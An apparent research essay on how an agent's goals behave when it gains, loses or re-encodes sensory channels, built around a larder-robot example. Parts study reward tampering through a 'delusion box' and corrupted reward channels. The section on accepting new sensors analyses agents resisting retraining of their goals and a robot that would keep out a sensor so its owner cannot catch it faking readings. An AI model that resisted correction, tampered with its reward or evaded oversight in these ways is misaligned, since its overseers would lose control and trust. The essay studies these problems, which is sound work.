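# Keeping an agent's goals stable when it gains new sensory channels

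## What is a goal defined over, and what can a new sensor change?

An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. It receives observations through sensory channels, each a stream of readings from a device such as a camera, microphone or thermometer. Its goal has to be defined in some set of terms. A robot's designers might use sensor readings, parts of the model that the robot uses for prediction, or their own everyday words, hoping that the robot ends up with something equivalent. They choose these terms with a particular set of senses in mind. If the agent later gains another sense, some terms can split in two, change meaning or fall out of use, and then it is unclear what the agent's goal has become.

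The problem arises when engineers fit a robot with touch or extend a language model from text to images. A similar, older problem arises when animals or people with existing aims gain a new sense. Artificial agents are the easiest to start with, because one can write the goal down exactly and check what happens to it.

### Models and what is in them

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict its observations from its actions. It usually includes latent variables, which are quantities the agent infers rather than observes directly. Most of what people think about is latent. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values relate to human models of the world, gives trees, rocks and cars as examples. A person's eyes receive photons, and the person infers the tree from them. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

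A world model's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to represent the world. Philosophers use the word for the study of what there is. In computer science, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains, ontology concerns what one assumes to exist in some domain for the purposes of a computation. For example, a stock-control program's ontology can include crates and omit molecules without implying that molecules don't exist.

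Do agents need world models at all? The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can do without an internal one. A theorem now limits how far that can go. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that its choices between alternative goals reveal the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in each recovered probability is at most

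$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a fifty-fifty transition, an agent that performs optimally on goals 51 steps deep must contain enough information to estimate the transition's probability *P* to within 0.1. The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and that agent's choices need not reveal any model. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a capable agent to contain a world model, but it does not guarantee that the model has a variable for the particular thing the agent's designers cared about.

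### Goals about readings and goals about things

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Agents over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes four things the function can assign numbers to: the agent's actions, its observations, the states of its environment and its own internal states. The essay's "twitch-bot" values only twitching. Its goal is defined over its actions, so a new sensor would give it nothing new to want. Most useful goals are more likely to be affected by a new sensor.

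An observation goal is about what the sensors report, while an environment goal is about the state of the world outside the agent, whatever the sensors report. *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online AI alignment reference, illustrates the difference with an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing the apricot. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants apricots behave the same way as long as presses and apricots coincide. They behave differently once the agent can easily make a fake apricot or get access to the button.

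People seem to have plenty of environment goals. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offers his dogs: they are out of sight and he cannot hear them, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy on the strength of that inference. He proposes building artificial agents along the same lines, in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states *z* of that model, weighting each by its probability. In simplified form,

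$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(z).$$

A sensor affects this formula through *P*, the agent's beliefs about which state it is in. The utilities *u(z)* don't refer to the sensor, so an environment goal seems more likely to stay stable when the sensors change. But the utilities do depend on the list of states *z*, which is part of the model.

### A robot in charge of a larder

For example, a robot might look after a larder with a scale under the shelf as its only sensor. The larder is in one of four states. The designers later fit a smell sensor that recognises fresh milk.

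| State of the larder | Probability | Scale | Smell sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh milk | 0.5 | full | fresh milk |
| Sour milk | 0.2 | full | no signal |
| A brick on the shelf scale | 0.1 | full | no signal |
| Nothing | 0.2 | empty | no signal |

The designers wrote one line that scores milk as 1 and no milk as 0. Taken literally, it also scores sour milk as 1. They may not have intended that, but with only a scale to work from, they had little reason to consider whether the milk was sour. The literal reading is enough for the arithmetic.

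The rule gives the brick a utility of 0, so the robot has to account for the chance that the brick is there. A "full" reading leaves three states with a total probability of 0.8, of which milk accounts for 0.7, so the expected utility is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. After an "empty" reading, it is 0. If the rule had been "the scale reads full", the brick would also have earned a 1.

### Addition, replacement and re-encoding

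In sensor addition, an agent gains a new channel and keeps the old ones. The larder robot keeps its scale and gains the smell sensor, which splits the old reading "full" into two cases. If the robot smells fresh milk, the expected utility is 1. If it doesn't, only sour milk and the brick are left, at odds of two to one, and the expected utility falls to about 0.67. Averaged over all readings, the expected utility is 0.7 both before and after, as it must be if the robot only looks and does nothing. The larder and the rule are unchanged, but the robot can now tell fresh milk from everything else on the shelf, and its designers wrote "milk" without saying whether freshness matters.

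Replacing a sensor is more disruptive than adding one. Suppose the smell sensor replaces the scale. A goal of keeping the scale at "full" then has no reading to apply to. The environment goal still makes sense, but the evidence for it has changed. A smell of fresh milk shows that fresh milk is on the shelf, while no smell leaves probabilities of 0.4 for sour milk, 0.2 for the brick and 0.4 for the bare shelf, for an expected utility of 0.4. When there is no smell, the robot can no longer tell a bare shelf from a loaded one. And unless the designers run both sensors together for a while, the robot never gets the paired readings it needs to learn how the new channel relates to the old.

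The third change, re-encoding, involves no new hardware. The agent keeps the same channels but relearns its internal representation. For example, the robot's first model might have had a variable for milk, which the goal pointed to. After more training, the robot might predict the scale's readings just as well with two other variables, the load in grams and the hours since the last delivery. The designers' rule would then still refer to the milk variable, which no longer exists.

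How much a change of encoding matters depends on the goal. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) describes two robots that expect the same event, one representing it by distance and speed and the other by the time remaining. One robot's models before and after retraining can differ in the same way. An object 10 metres away approaching at 2 metres per second will arrive in five seconds, and so will one 20 metres away approaching at 4 metres per second. After switching from the first encoding to the second, a robot can still represent the goal "be ready when it arrives" but not "stop it at 10 metres", because the time remaining doesn't determine the distance. Mastrogiovanni argues more generally that two agents can leave a disagreement unresolved if it makes no difference to their task. By the same reasoning, a re-encoding can harmlessly drop a distinction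 that the goal never depended on.

Even when the new model has kept all the information the goal depends on, the agent must still find that information in the model. Hibbard's agents search the learned model for a structure that matches a specification, such as a person's name and photograph. He notes that the match may change as the agent learns, and that there may be no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. Ontology identification is the general problem of keeping a goal on the same external facts, however the model comes to represent them. LessWrong's *ontology identification* page treats it as open even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

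*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise for agents who are part of the world they model, is somewhat reassuring: people do not define their values at the level of fundamental physics, so they can keep those values when their theory of physics changes. That helps with a robot that discovers molecules, but it helps less with the smell sensor, which distinguishes between kinds of milk, because the designers wrote the goal in terms of milk.

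Real upgrades tend to mix these cases. Engineers who add a sensor often retrain the robot's model to use it, so addition and re-encoding happen at once.

### Three ways to keep a goal

"The robot kept its goal" can mean at least three things. The robot may have stable behaviour, meaning it acts as before in old situations. It may have a stable ranking, meaning it orders the old outcomes as before. Or it may have stable reference, meaning its goal still concerns the same things in the world. The larder example shows that a robot can have some of these without the others.

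The robot can go to the shop, which subtracts 0.2 from its utility but is certain to get it milk. With the scale alone, it goes when the reading is "empty". When the reading is "full" it stays at home, because before that subtraction a trip would raise its expected utility only from 0.875 to 1, a gain of 0.125. With the smell sensor added, a "full" reading and no smell of fresh milk raise the gain to about 0.33, which is enough to justify the trip. So when there is sour milk on the shelf, the robot now goes to the shop, where before it stayed at home. Its ranking of the four states hasn't changed, and its goal is still about milk. It acts differently because it is better informed, and a designer who insisted on stable behaviour would be asking it to ignore its new sensor.

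An agent's behaviour can also stay the same when its goal changes. Suppose a re-encoding leaves the word "milk" attached to the variable for load on the shelf. The robot still goes to the shop on "empty" and stays at home on "full", but its goal now concerns weight, and the value it assigns to a brick on the shelf has risen from 0 to 1. As long as the shop sells only milk, no one could detect the change by watching the robot.

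The ranking of the old outcomes can stay the same even when the goal's reference changes. If the relearned goal is "liquid on the shelf", fresh and sour milk still get 1, and the brick and the bare shelf still get 0. A jug of water would reveal the change, but water was not among the old outcomes. If the robot also gets the smell sensor, it makes its extra shopping trips, so only the ranking is left of the three. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a more troubling version, in which an agent learns its goal as a classifier over the states of its world model and relearns the classifier from the original labelled examples whenever the model changes. Relearning can change the goal even if every old example keeps its label, because "what the humans labelled as milk" fits those examples at least as well as "milk" does. More examples of the same kind cannot separate the two, because they also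 come with human labels.

A new sensor can also change how an agent ranks outcomes without changing what its goal refers to. Suppose the robot, once it can smell, starts to count sour milk as 0.3. Its goal is still about milk, but two outcomes that used to tie no longer do. Whether this is damage or an improvement depends on what the designers meant by "milk".

Stable reference is the hardest of the three to test and presumably the one a designer cares about most. It also presupposes that the goal referred to something that exists. *The Pointers Problem* raises the case of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, that goal has no object for even a careful translation to preserve.

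### The case that the first paper set aside

When an agent's goal no longer makes sense in its new model, the problem is usually called an "ontological crisis". The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which opens with the example of an agent that has been taught classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, which may contain no atoms as such, and has to work out what its goal now means. LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a human parallel.

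De Blanc notes that one way to avoid the crisis is to define utility entirely over sequences of percepts, because the set of possible sequences "does not change". That is true only while the sensors stay the same. The larder robot began with two possible readings. With the smell sensor, it has four possible pairs of readings, and its model rules out one of them, an empty scale with a smell of fresh milk.

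De Blanc rejects percept-based goals for another reason, which is that designers care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. De Blanc instead offers a method for translating a utility function from an old model to a new one. The method still assumes that the set of sensor symbols is a fixed property of the agent's body, and De Blanc sets aside models with different sets. In the paper's worked example, an agent that believed its corridor had four positions learns that it has five, but its three possible readings (left end, right end, neither) stay the same. The translation relies on comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to each reading, which is impossible if the models have different lists of readings. In the closing section, De Blanc leaves to later researchers the question of what an agent should do with its goal when its sensors themselves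 are replaced.

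## Why not leave the goal attached to the old sensors?

Leaving the goal unchanged is the simplest answer to the question de Blanc left open, but it keeps the goal fixed only in terms of sensor readings, which de Blanc had already rejected as a proxy for what designers care about. If the designers wrote the goal in terms of the old readings, it still applies to those readings after a new sensor is added, and the agent can ignore the new ones when it scores an outcome.

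### A sensor as a way of grouping states

If we ignore noise, a sensor is a function from states of the world to readings. An agent with only that sensor can't distinguish states that produce the same reading, so the sensor divides the states into groups, which together form a partition. In the larder, the scale distinguishes only the bare shelf from the other states, and the smell sensor distinguishes only fresh milk from the others. An agent with both sensors can distinguish any two states that either sensor distinguishes, which leaves three groups: fresh milk alone, the bare shelf alone, and a group containing both sour milk and the brick.

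One sensor refines another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other sensor. Anyone who has the finer reading can then work out the coarser one. *Sensor Lattices* (LaValle, 2019) arranges all possible sensors into a hierarchy of power, from a sensor whose reading never changes to one that gives a different reading in every state. Many pairs of sensors have no order between them. For example, neither the scale nor the smell sensor refines the other, because a full scale does not show whether the milk is fresh and a missing smell does not show whether the shelf is bare.

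Sensor addition always produces a refinement. If *y* is the old reading and *z* the new one, the pair (*y*, *z*) determines *y*, so any utility function over the old readings extends to the pairs at once:

$$U(y,z)=U(y).$$

The extended function gives every pair a number that doesn't depend on *z*, and it ranks the old readings as before. When a sensor is replaced, the old function is guaranteed to carry over only if the new sensor refines the old one, as a scale that reads in grams refines one that reads only "full" or "empty".

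An agent whose goal stays attached to its old sensors may still behave differently after it gains a new one, because a reading it doesn't care about can help it predict one it does care about. Suppose a robot wants the scale to read "full" tomorrow, and its owner throws out sour milk every evening. The robot can now use its smell sensor to predict whether the milk will be thrown out, even though its utility function gives smell no weight.

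### What the smell sensor is worth

Suppose restocking the larder now takes 0.4 points off the robot's score and always yields fresh milk, while putting a brick on the scale takes off 0.1. The robot reads its sensors once and then restocks, places a brick or does nothing. It might have either of two goals. One gives 1 point for fresh milk and 0 for everything else, and the other gives 1 point whenever the scale reads "full".

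| Readings | Probability | Best action if fresh milk counts | Value | Best action if "full" counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scale only* | | | | | |
| Full | 0.8 | nothing | 0.625 | nothing | 1 |
| Empty | 0.2 | restock | 0.6 | brick | 0.9 |
| **Expected value** | | | **0.62** | | **0.98** |
| *Scale and smell* | | | | | |
| Full, fresh milk | 0.5 | nothing | 1 | nothing | 1 |
| Full, no signal | 0.3 | restock | 0.6 | nothing | 1 |
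| Empty, no signal | 0.2 | restock | 0.6 | brick | 0.9 |
| **Expected value** | | | **0.80** | | **0.98** |

If the goal is fresh milk, the smell sensor is worth 0.18. With only the scale, the robot doesn't restock a full shelf, because a 0.625 chance of fresh milk is slightly better than the 0.6 it would get by restocking. The smell sensor detects the 30% of cases where the full shelf holds sour milk or a brick, and restocking gains 0.6 in each.

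The smell sensor would also reach 0.80 by itself, since the robot's decision depends only on whether there is fresh milk. *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies* (2025) gives the general condition for a policy that chooses each action from the current reading. A sensor suffices for the policy exactly when it never gives the same reading in two states where the policy takes different actions.

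If "full" counts as success, the new sensor has no value. The robot puts a brick on a bare shelf with either set of sensors, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6. The larder then holds fresh milk half the time, the same as it would without the robot.

In neither case does the extra sensor make the robot worse off by its own standard. This is an instance of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in a general form in the early 1950s and that I. J. Good proved for a single decision-maker in 1967. For a fixed utility function over states, free information never lowers the best expected value. If *a* is the agent's action, then for every old reading *y*

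$$\sum_z P(z\mid y)\,\max_a E[u\mid y,z,a]\;\ge\;\max_a E[u\mid y,a].$$

On the left the agent chooses after seeing *z*, and on the right it chooses without it. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that sees *z* can still choose the same action whatever *z* is. For the fresh-milk goal and a "full" reading, the left side is 0.85 and the right side is 0.625. Blackwell also proved a converse, which implies that among noise-free sensors, one is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if it refines the other. For these sensors, his ordering therefore agrees with LaValle's.

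The theorem holds only when the information is free, the utility function stays the same, and nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) extends LaValle's hierarchy to tasks in which more information is not always better. A cleaning robot that should not learn what is in its owner's letters might have such a task. The theorem also holds whether or not the utility function is a good one, so it applies equally to the robot with the bricks.

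### Agents that can falsify their own readings

The most studied agent with a goal attached to one channel is AIXI, an idealised design by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter proved it optimal but uncomputable, so it serves as a theoretical limit. Each of its observations has two parts, a reward and everything else, and its utility is the reward. A new camera would add to the second part and leave the goal unchanged.

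Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents like this would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The brick on the scale is a crude example. They argue, without giving a complete proof, that a reward-maximising agent would set its reward to the maximum of 1 and keep it there. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence and *r* the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The first quantity is larger once

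$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

More senses apparently would not have helped. A reward-maximising agent has to overwrite only its reward, so it still receives accurate information about everything else. It could see through a new camera that its real task was not being done, and its utility would stay at 1. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations has to overwrite its observations, so it blinds itself. Ring and Orseau expect the same of an agent that aims to predict its observations correctly. Of the designs they examined, only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because observations it makes up teach it little.

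Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions as a remedy and tested the idea on two small worlds. The first has three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them and scores 1 when its action matches the third. It can infer that the third exists because the two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps, which is too long for two on/off variables to produce on their own. The agent can also overwrite both observations. Hibbard proves that it won't, because false readings would make its estimate of the hidden variable less accurate and so lower its expected score. In the second world, overwriting would cut the agent's long-run score from 0.875 to 0.5. These are two examples and not a general theorem, but the reasoning seems to apply more widely, because an agent that cares about a hidden state has a motive to keep observing it accurately.

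A new sensor can also break a model-based goal in a way that could never break U(*y*, *z*) = U(*y*), which depends only on the old readings. In Hibbard's first world, the agent has to find the variable that fits the description "the environment variable that neither of the two channels observes." Suppose we add a third channel that reports on some further feature of the world. To predict that channel, the model acquires another variable that neither original channel observes, so the description now fits two variables. Hibbard mentions multiple matches as a way for the description to fail, but doesn't mention new sensors as a cause.

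Hibbard considers three levels of knowledge that designers might have about the environment. Designers who know it completely, as in chess, can write the goal in terms of a ready-made model. Those who know part of it, as in the physical world, can describe things for the agent to find. In his view, those who know nothing about it cannot define a model-based utility function at all. But he doubts that they could choose a sensible function of the readings either, which suggests that a goal over readings is not a safe fallback for them. He makes no exception for a reward channel, since relying on one assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do. This seems right for the larder, where "keep the scale at full" looked reasonable only because the designers already knew that a loaded shelf usually means milk.

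### When channels can check one another

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how an agent can pursue its true reward when the reward it observes may be wrong. In their example, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the truth from the start.

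Without assumptions about which readings are wrong, the agent cannot reliably do well. Everitt and colleagues prove that every strategy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible strategy. Their proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the sensor's errors change to compensate. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false and its reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round.

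An agent can still perform badly when the number of faulty states is limited. Suppose it knows the maximum number of states that give false readings, can move freely, and has many rewarding states to choose from. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which its average regret still approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be faulty. For 100 such states that is 0.99, and the worst possible regret is 1. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward. An environment goal therefore doesn't prevent high regret if the agent's only evidence comes from a channel it can't check.

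The difficulty arises because the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues then let it learn about a state without being there, for example from a person's careful evaluation or from stories about what people value. The agent can then discover the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states. If at most *q* reports are wrong, a majority of 2*q* + 1 must be right.

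Their reports come from different states, but the same count works for different sensory channels that measure the same thing. If one channel may be faulty, three are enough. This count depends on a limit on how many channels can fail together. A brick can cause a misleading reading on three scales as easily as on one, so three scales would not provide three independent votes. A smell sensor is a better check on a scale because a brick has no effect on it, but the two measure different quantities, so a simple vote between them would make no sense.

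None of this helps a robot whose utility is U(*y*). Its goal is for the scale to read full, and a full reading meets that goal whatever is on the shelf, so the smell sensor cannot show that the reading is wrong for the robot's purposes. Cross-checking is useful only if the goal concerns something that both channels give evidence about.

### Goals that take in every sensor

Some goals can't stay attached to the old sensors, because their definition refers to all the sensors the agent has. Empowerment is the clearest example. Researchers proposed it as a general drive for agents without a particular task, on the idea that it is usually good to keep one's options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions *A* to its later sensor readings *S*:

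$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Here *I*(*A*; *S*) is the information, in bits, that the readings carry about the actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. Empowerment depends on influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, showed that seeking empowerment can produce purposeful behaviour. They instructed a simulated cart with a hinged pole only to seek high empowerment, measured through a sensor for the pole's angle, and it balanced the pole.

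A new sensor can change what such an agent prefers. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent that moves about a grid with a box in the middle. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, every position has the same empowerment, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Once it can sense the box, positions near the box have higher empowerment. The agent can't do anything to the box that it couldn't do before, but it can now distinguish the outcomes of pushing it. If the box is too heavy to push, sensing it makes no difference.

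The result is stranger in the larder, where adding a smell sensor makes a robot that seeks empowerment prefer sour milk to fresh, although nobody has edited its goal. The robot can restock, place a brick or do nothing. With the scale alone, these actions can produce two different readings from a bare shelf, worth 1 bit, but only one from any loaded shelf, worth 0, so the robot is indifferent between sour and fresh milk. With the smell sensor added, a bare shelf offers three combinations of readings, or about 1.58 bits. Sour milk offers two, or 1 bit, because restocking would bring the smell of fresh milk. Fresh milk still offers only one, or 0 bits.

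Too much sensing can also erase an agent's preferences. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken. Wherever the agent starts, each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor reading, so all positions score the same. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

A designer can prevent these changes by fixing which readings count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If the designer leaves the new channel out of that matrix, the agent can use the channel for prediction without seeking influence over it. This is again U(*y*, *z*) = U(*y*), and it requires someone to decide which channels to include.

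Active inference makes that decision explicit for every channel. In this theory, which began in neuroscience, an agent acts partly to obtain the observations it prefers and partly to learn about the world. Its preferences are represented as a probability distribution over observations, with higher probability on the ones it prefers. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that designers generally have to specify this distribution in advance, since such agents can't usually learn what they should do. A channel added later therefore has no preferences attached to it, and the designers need a default.

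One option is to make all its readings equally preferred. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) does this in two case studies of mechanical systems, where one channel serves only to tell the agent what context it is in. Equal preference sounds neutral but isn't quite. Active inference penalises an action by its "risk", the divergence of the predicted readings *Q* from the preferred ones. For a channel with *n* equally preferred readings, the risk is

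$$\log_2 n - H(Q),$$

where *H*(*Q*) measures how uncertain the prediction is. For a smell sensor with two signals, a certain prediction costs 1 bit and a fifty-fifty prediction costs nothing. Together with a second term that penalises noisy readings, this makes the agent seek out smells that it can learn something from.

That curiosity has the most effect when the agent's actions matter little to the old goal. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020) explains that when the available actions offer little of what an agent prefers, the value of information dominates its choice. A larder robot whose scale shows that the shelves are full might spend its day smelling them.

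Another option is to give the channel no preferences at all. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) describes this as "liking whatever we predict will happen". The preferred distribution then always matches the prediction, so the channel's risk is zero. Both options count as having no preference about the new sense, but they can lead to different behaviour.

### Would the agent accept the new sensor?

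An agent that can modify itself might be able to refuse an upgrade, and it would presumably judge the offer by its current goal. Hibbard proves a version of Stephen Omohundro's 2008 claim that AI agents will try to protect their utility functions from modification. Hibbard's agent can replace its own program at every step, and it ranks the candidates by its present utility function. Its current program already makes the best choice by that function, so no replacement can score higher. If the agent switches only for a strict improvement, it never switches. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function.

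Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop that assumption. They argue that, in a special case, the best reward-maximising agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The box already supplies the reward, so the only remaining risk is losing the program that uses the box.

The proof doesn't strictly cover a new sensor, because it fixes the set of possible observations, as de Blanc's method does. Hibbard treats better senses as a change to the agent's physical implementation and suggests that a model-based utility function may motivate an agent to seek them. The larder robot is an example if its goal is fresh milk, since it would give up as much as 0.18 to get the smell sensor.

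But suppose the sensor comes with retraining that would change the goal to "the scale reads full". The retrained robot would have fresh milk half the time and waste an average of 0.02 on bricks, for a value of 0.48 under the present goal. The robot can get 0.62 by staying as it is, so it would turn down the sensor and the retraining together. An agent can therefore want a sensor and still resist the retraining that engineers usually do when they install one.

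A robot that already has the goal "the scale reads full" has an expected value of 0.98 with or without the smell sensor, so it gains nothing from having it. It might even object if its owner could use the sensor to catch the robot placing bricks and forbid that. The robot would then have to restock instead, which would lower its expected value to 0.92, so it would give up as much as 0.06 of expected value to keep the sensor out of the larder.

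An empowerment-seeking agent may be too willing to accept new sensors. An extra channel can't reduce the information that its readings carry about its actions, so if the agent counts all its future sensors, adding one that uses no other resources never lowers its score. It would gain most from a sensor that records its own actions, which would give it the highest possible score everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the sensor layouts with the highest empowerment and got sensible results, but they allowed only detectors of an outside signal. If the agent counts only the sensors it has today, a new one helps it only with prediction. Designers would have to decide whether "the agent's sensors" includes future ones before offering it any.

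The smell sensor is worth 0.18 to the robot only if the robot knows which signal goes with fresh milk. Until it learns this, the readings give it no reason to change any decision, so the sensor is worth nothing.

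## Can an agent work out what an unlabelled sensor measures?

Unless an engineer tells the larder robot which smell signal goes with fresh milk, the robot has to find out from the signals and from how they change when it acts. Roboticists call this bootstrapping from raw sensors. They usually study an extreme version in which the agent starts without knowing what any of its sensors or motors do. Such agents can learn how their sensors are laid out and how to control some of the readings, but they don't learn which of those readings, if any, a goal was about.

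### Sorting the sensors

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) simulated a small robot in a room six metres by four. Ten times a second, the learning agent receives 29 numbers between 0 and 1. The first 24 come from sensors that measure the distance to the nearest object in different directions, up to one metre. One of these sensors is defective and always reads 0.2. The 25th number is the battery voltage. The last four form a compass, in which the number for the robot's approximate heading is 1 and the others are 0. The agent also has two motor signals, which drive the left and right treads. It is given the number of inputs and outputs and the fact that nothing changes when both motor signals are zero.

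The agent starts by choosing motor signals at random and holding each choice for a second. After five minutes it has 3,000 observations. It then compares every pair of sensors *i* and *j* in two ways:

$$d_1(i,j)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_i(t)-x_j(t)|,\qquad d_2(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l}|f_i(l)-f_j(l)|.$$

The first measure is the average difference between the two sensors' readings *x* at the same moment, over *T* observations. It is small for neighbouring distance sensors, which usually face the same wall. The second measure compares how often the sensors give each value, where *f<sub>i</sub>*(*l*) is the share of the time that sensor *i* reads within the *l*-th of 50 intervals. It separates different kinds of sensor, such as a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 and a light sensor that can read anything in between.

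Each sensor has its own threshold on each measure, equal to twice its distance from its nearest neighbour. Two sensors count as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them is below both their thresholds. By this test, the front sensor is similar to the two on either side of it but not to the one at the back, which faces a different wall. The agent therefore takes the transitive closure of these similarities, which means that if A is similar to B and B is similar to C, all three go into one group, even if A and C are not similar to each other. This puts the 23 working distance sensors into one group and leaves the defective sensor, the battery gauge and the four compass elements each in a group of its own. The compass elements belong to a single instrument, but only one of them reads 1 at a time, which counts as disagreement on the first measure.

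The agent next works out how the grouped sensors are arranged. It treats *d*<sub>1</sub> as a physical distance and looks for positions that fit all 253 pairs. An exact fit can take up to 22 dimensions, so the agent uses metric scaling, a statistical technique that ranks the dimensions by how much of the variation each explains. It keeps the dimensions before the largest drop in variation explained, which leaves two. After some adjustment the sensors form a ring, with a gap where the defective one should be. The ring and its mirror image have the same distances between sensors, so the agent can't yet tell clockwise from anticlockwise.

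Later work recovered more than a rough layout. In *Bootstrapping Vehicles*, Censi (2013) used the correlations between pixels' brightness to work out the direction in which each pixel of a real camera points. In one test, the recordings were made by walking around a university campus while waving the camera by hand. Compared with ordinary calibration, the average error was 0.7 degrees for a camera with a narrow view, 3.5 degrees for a wide-angle camera and 9.5 degrees for one with an all-round view. Multidimensional scaling, the family of techniques that includes metric scaling, gave errors of about 15, 6 and 32 degrees on the same recordings.

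### Finding out what the motors do

Once the sensors have positions, the agent can detect motion. If a low reading passes from one sensor to its neighbour, something has probably moved past the robot, or the robot has moved past it. Pierce and Kuipers use these shifts to compute a motion field, which gives the direction and strength of the apparent movement at every sensor. Over 20 minutes, the agent tries many combinations of motor signals and averages the motion field that each one produces.

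It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of data. The motors can produce two of these patterns, one in which the readings rotate around the ring and one in which they stream from front to back. The agent looks for the motor signals that best produce each pattern. Driving the treads in opposite directions produces the rotation, and driving them together produces the streaming. These are the agent's primitive actions, which a person would call turning and advancing.

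The same procedure worked on a simulated robot with different motor controls, where one signal turns the robot and the other advances it. The agent ended up with the same two primitive actions, because it defines them by their effect on the sensors. A plan written in terms of turning and advancing could therefore work on either robot.

The method also worked with the "roving eye", a simulated camera that slides and rotates above a photograph of the Oregon coast and sees one square centimetre at a time. The agent worked out from 25 unlabelled light readings that the sensors formed a five-by-five grid. It also found three primitive actions, two for sliding and one for rotating. Pierce and Kuipers took the roving eye through fewer stages than the wheeled robot, because the next stage would have needed additional ways of processing images.

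### Finding something to control

In that next stage, the agent looks for quantities it can control. It generates candidates by simple operations on its inputs, such as taking the smallest reading in a group or tracking a local minimum around the ring. It then tests whether it can predict how each candidate *y* will respond to the primitive actions. A candidate that passes is called a local state variable, and its rate of change is approximately

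$$\dot y=\sum_j m_j u_j,$$

where *u<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of primitive action *j* and *m<sub>j</sub>* is its effect, which may depend on the situation.

Only the local minimum passes. People would call it the distance to a nearby wall. Turning doesn't change it, while advancing reduces it if the wall is ahead, increases it if the wall is behind and barely affects it if the wall is alongside. The agent learns this by noting which of the 23 sensors has the minimum and measuring the effect of advancing separately for each sensor.

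The agent can then build two kinds of behaviour. A homing behaviour moves the robot towards or away from a wall until the distance reaches a target value. A path-following behaviour holds that distance while the robot moves along the wall, making small turns to correct drift. When Pierce and Kuipers moved the robot to a T-shaped room and erased its behaviours, the agent relearned them using its existing model of the sensors and motors. The relearned behaviours then worked without further training in an empty rectangular room.

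The agent has learned to follow walls, but it has no reason to prefer one distance from a wall to another. Pierce and Kuipers set the target at half the variable's maximum value and treat choosing a better one as outside the scope of their work. Which variables the agent chooses to control also has little to do with what a designer might want. The agent rejects battery voltage because it falls so slowly that the agent classes it as constant. Someone who wanted the robot to stay charged would probably consider the voltage the most important of the 29 numbers.

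### When the room misleads the agent

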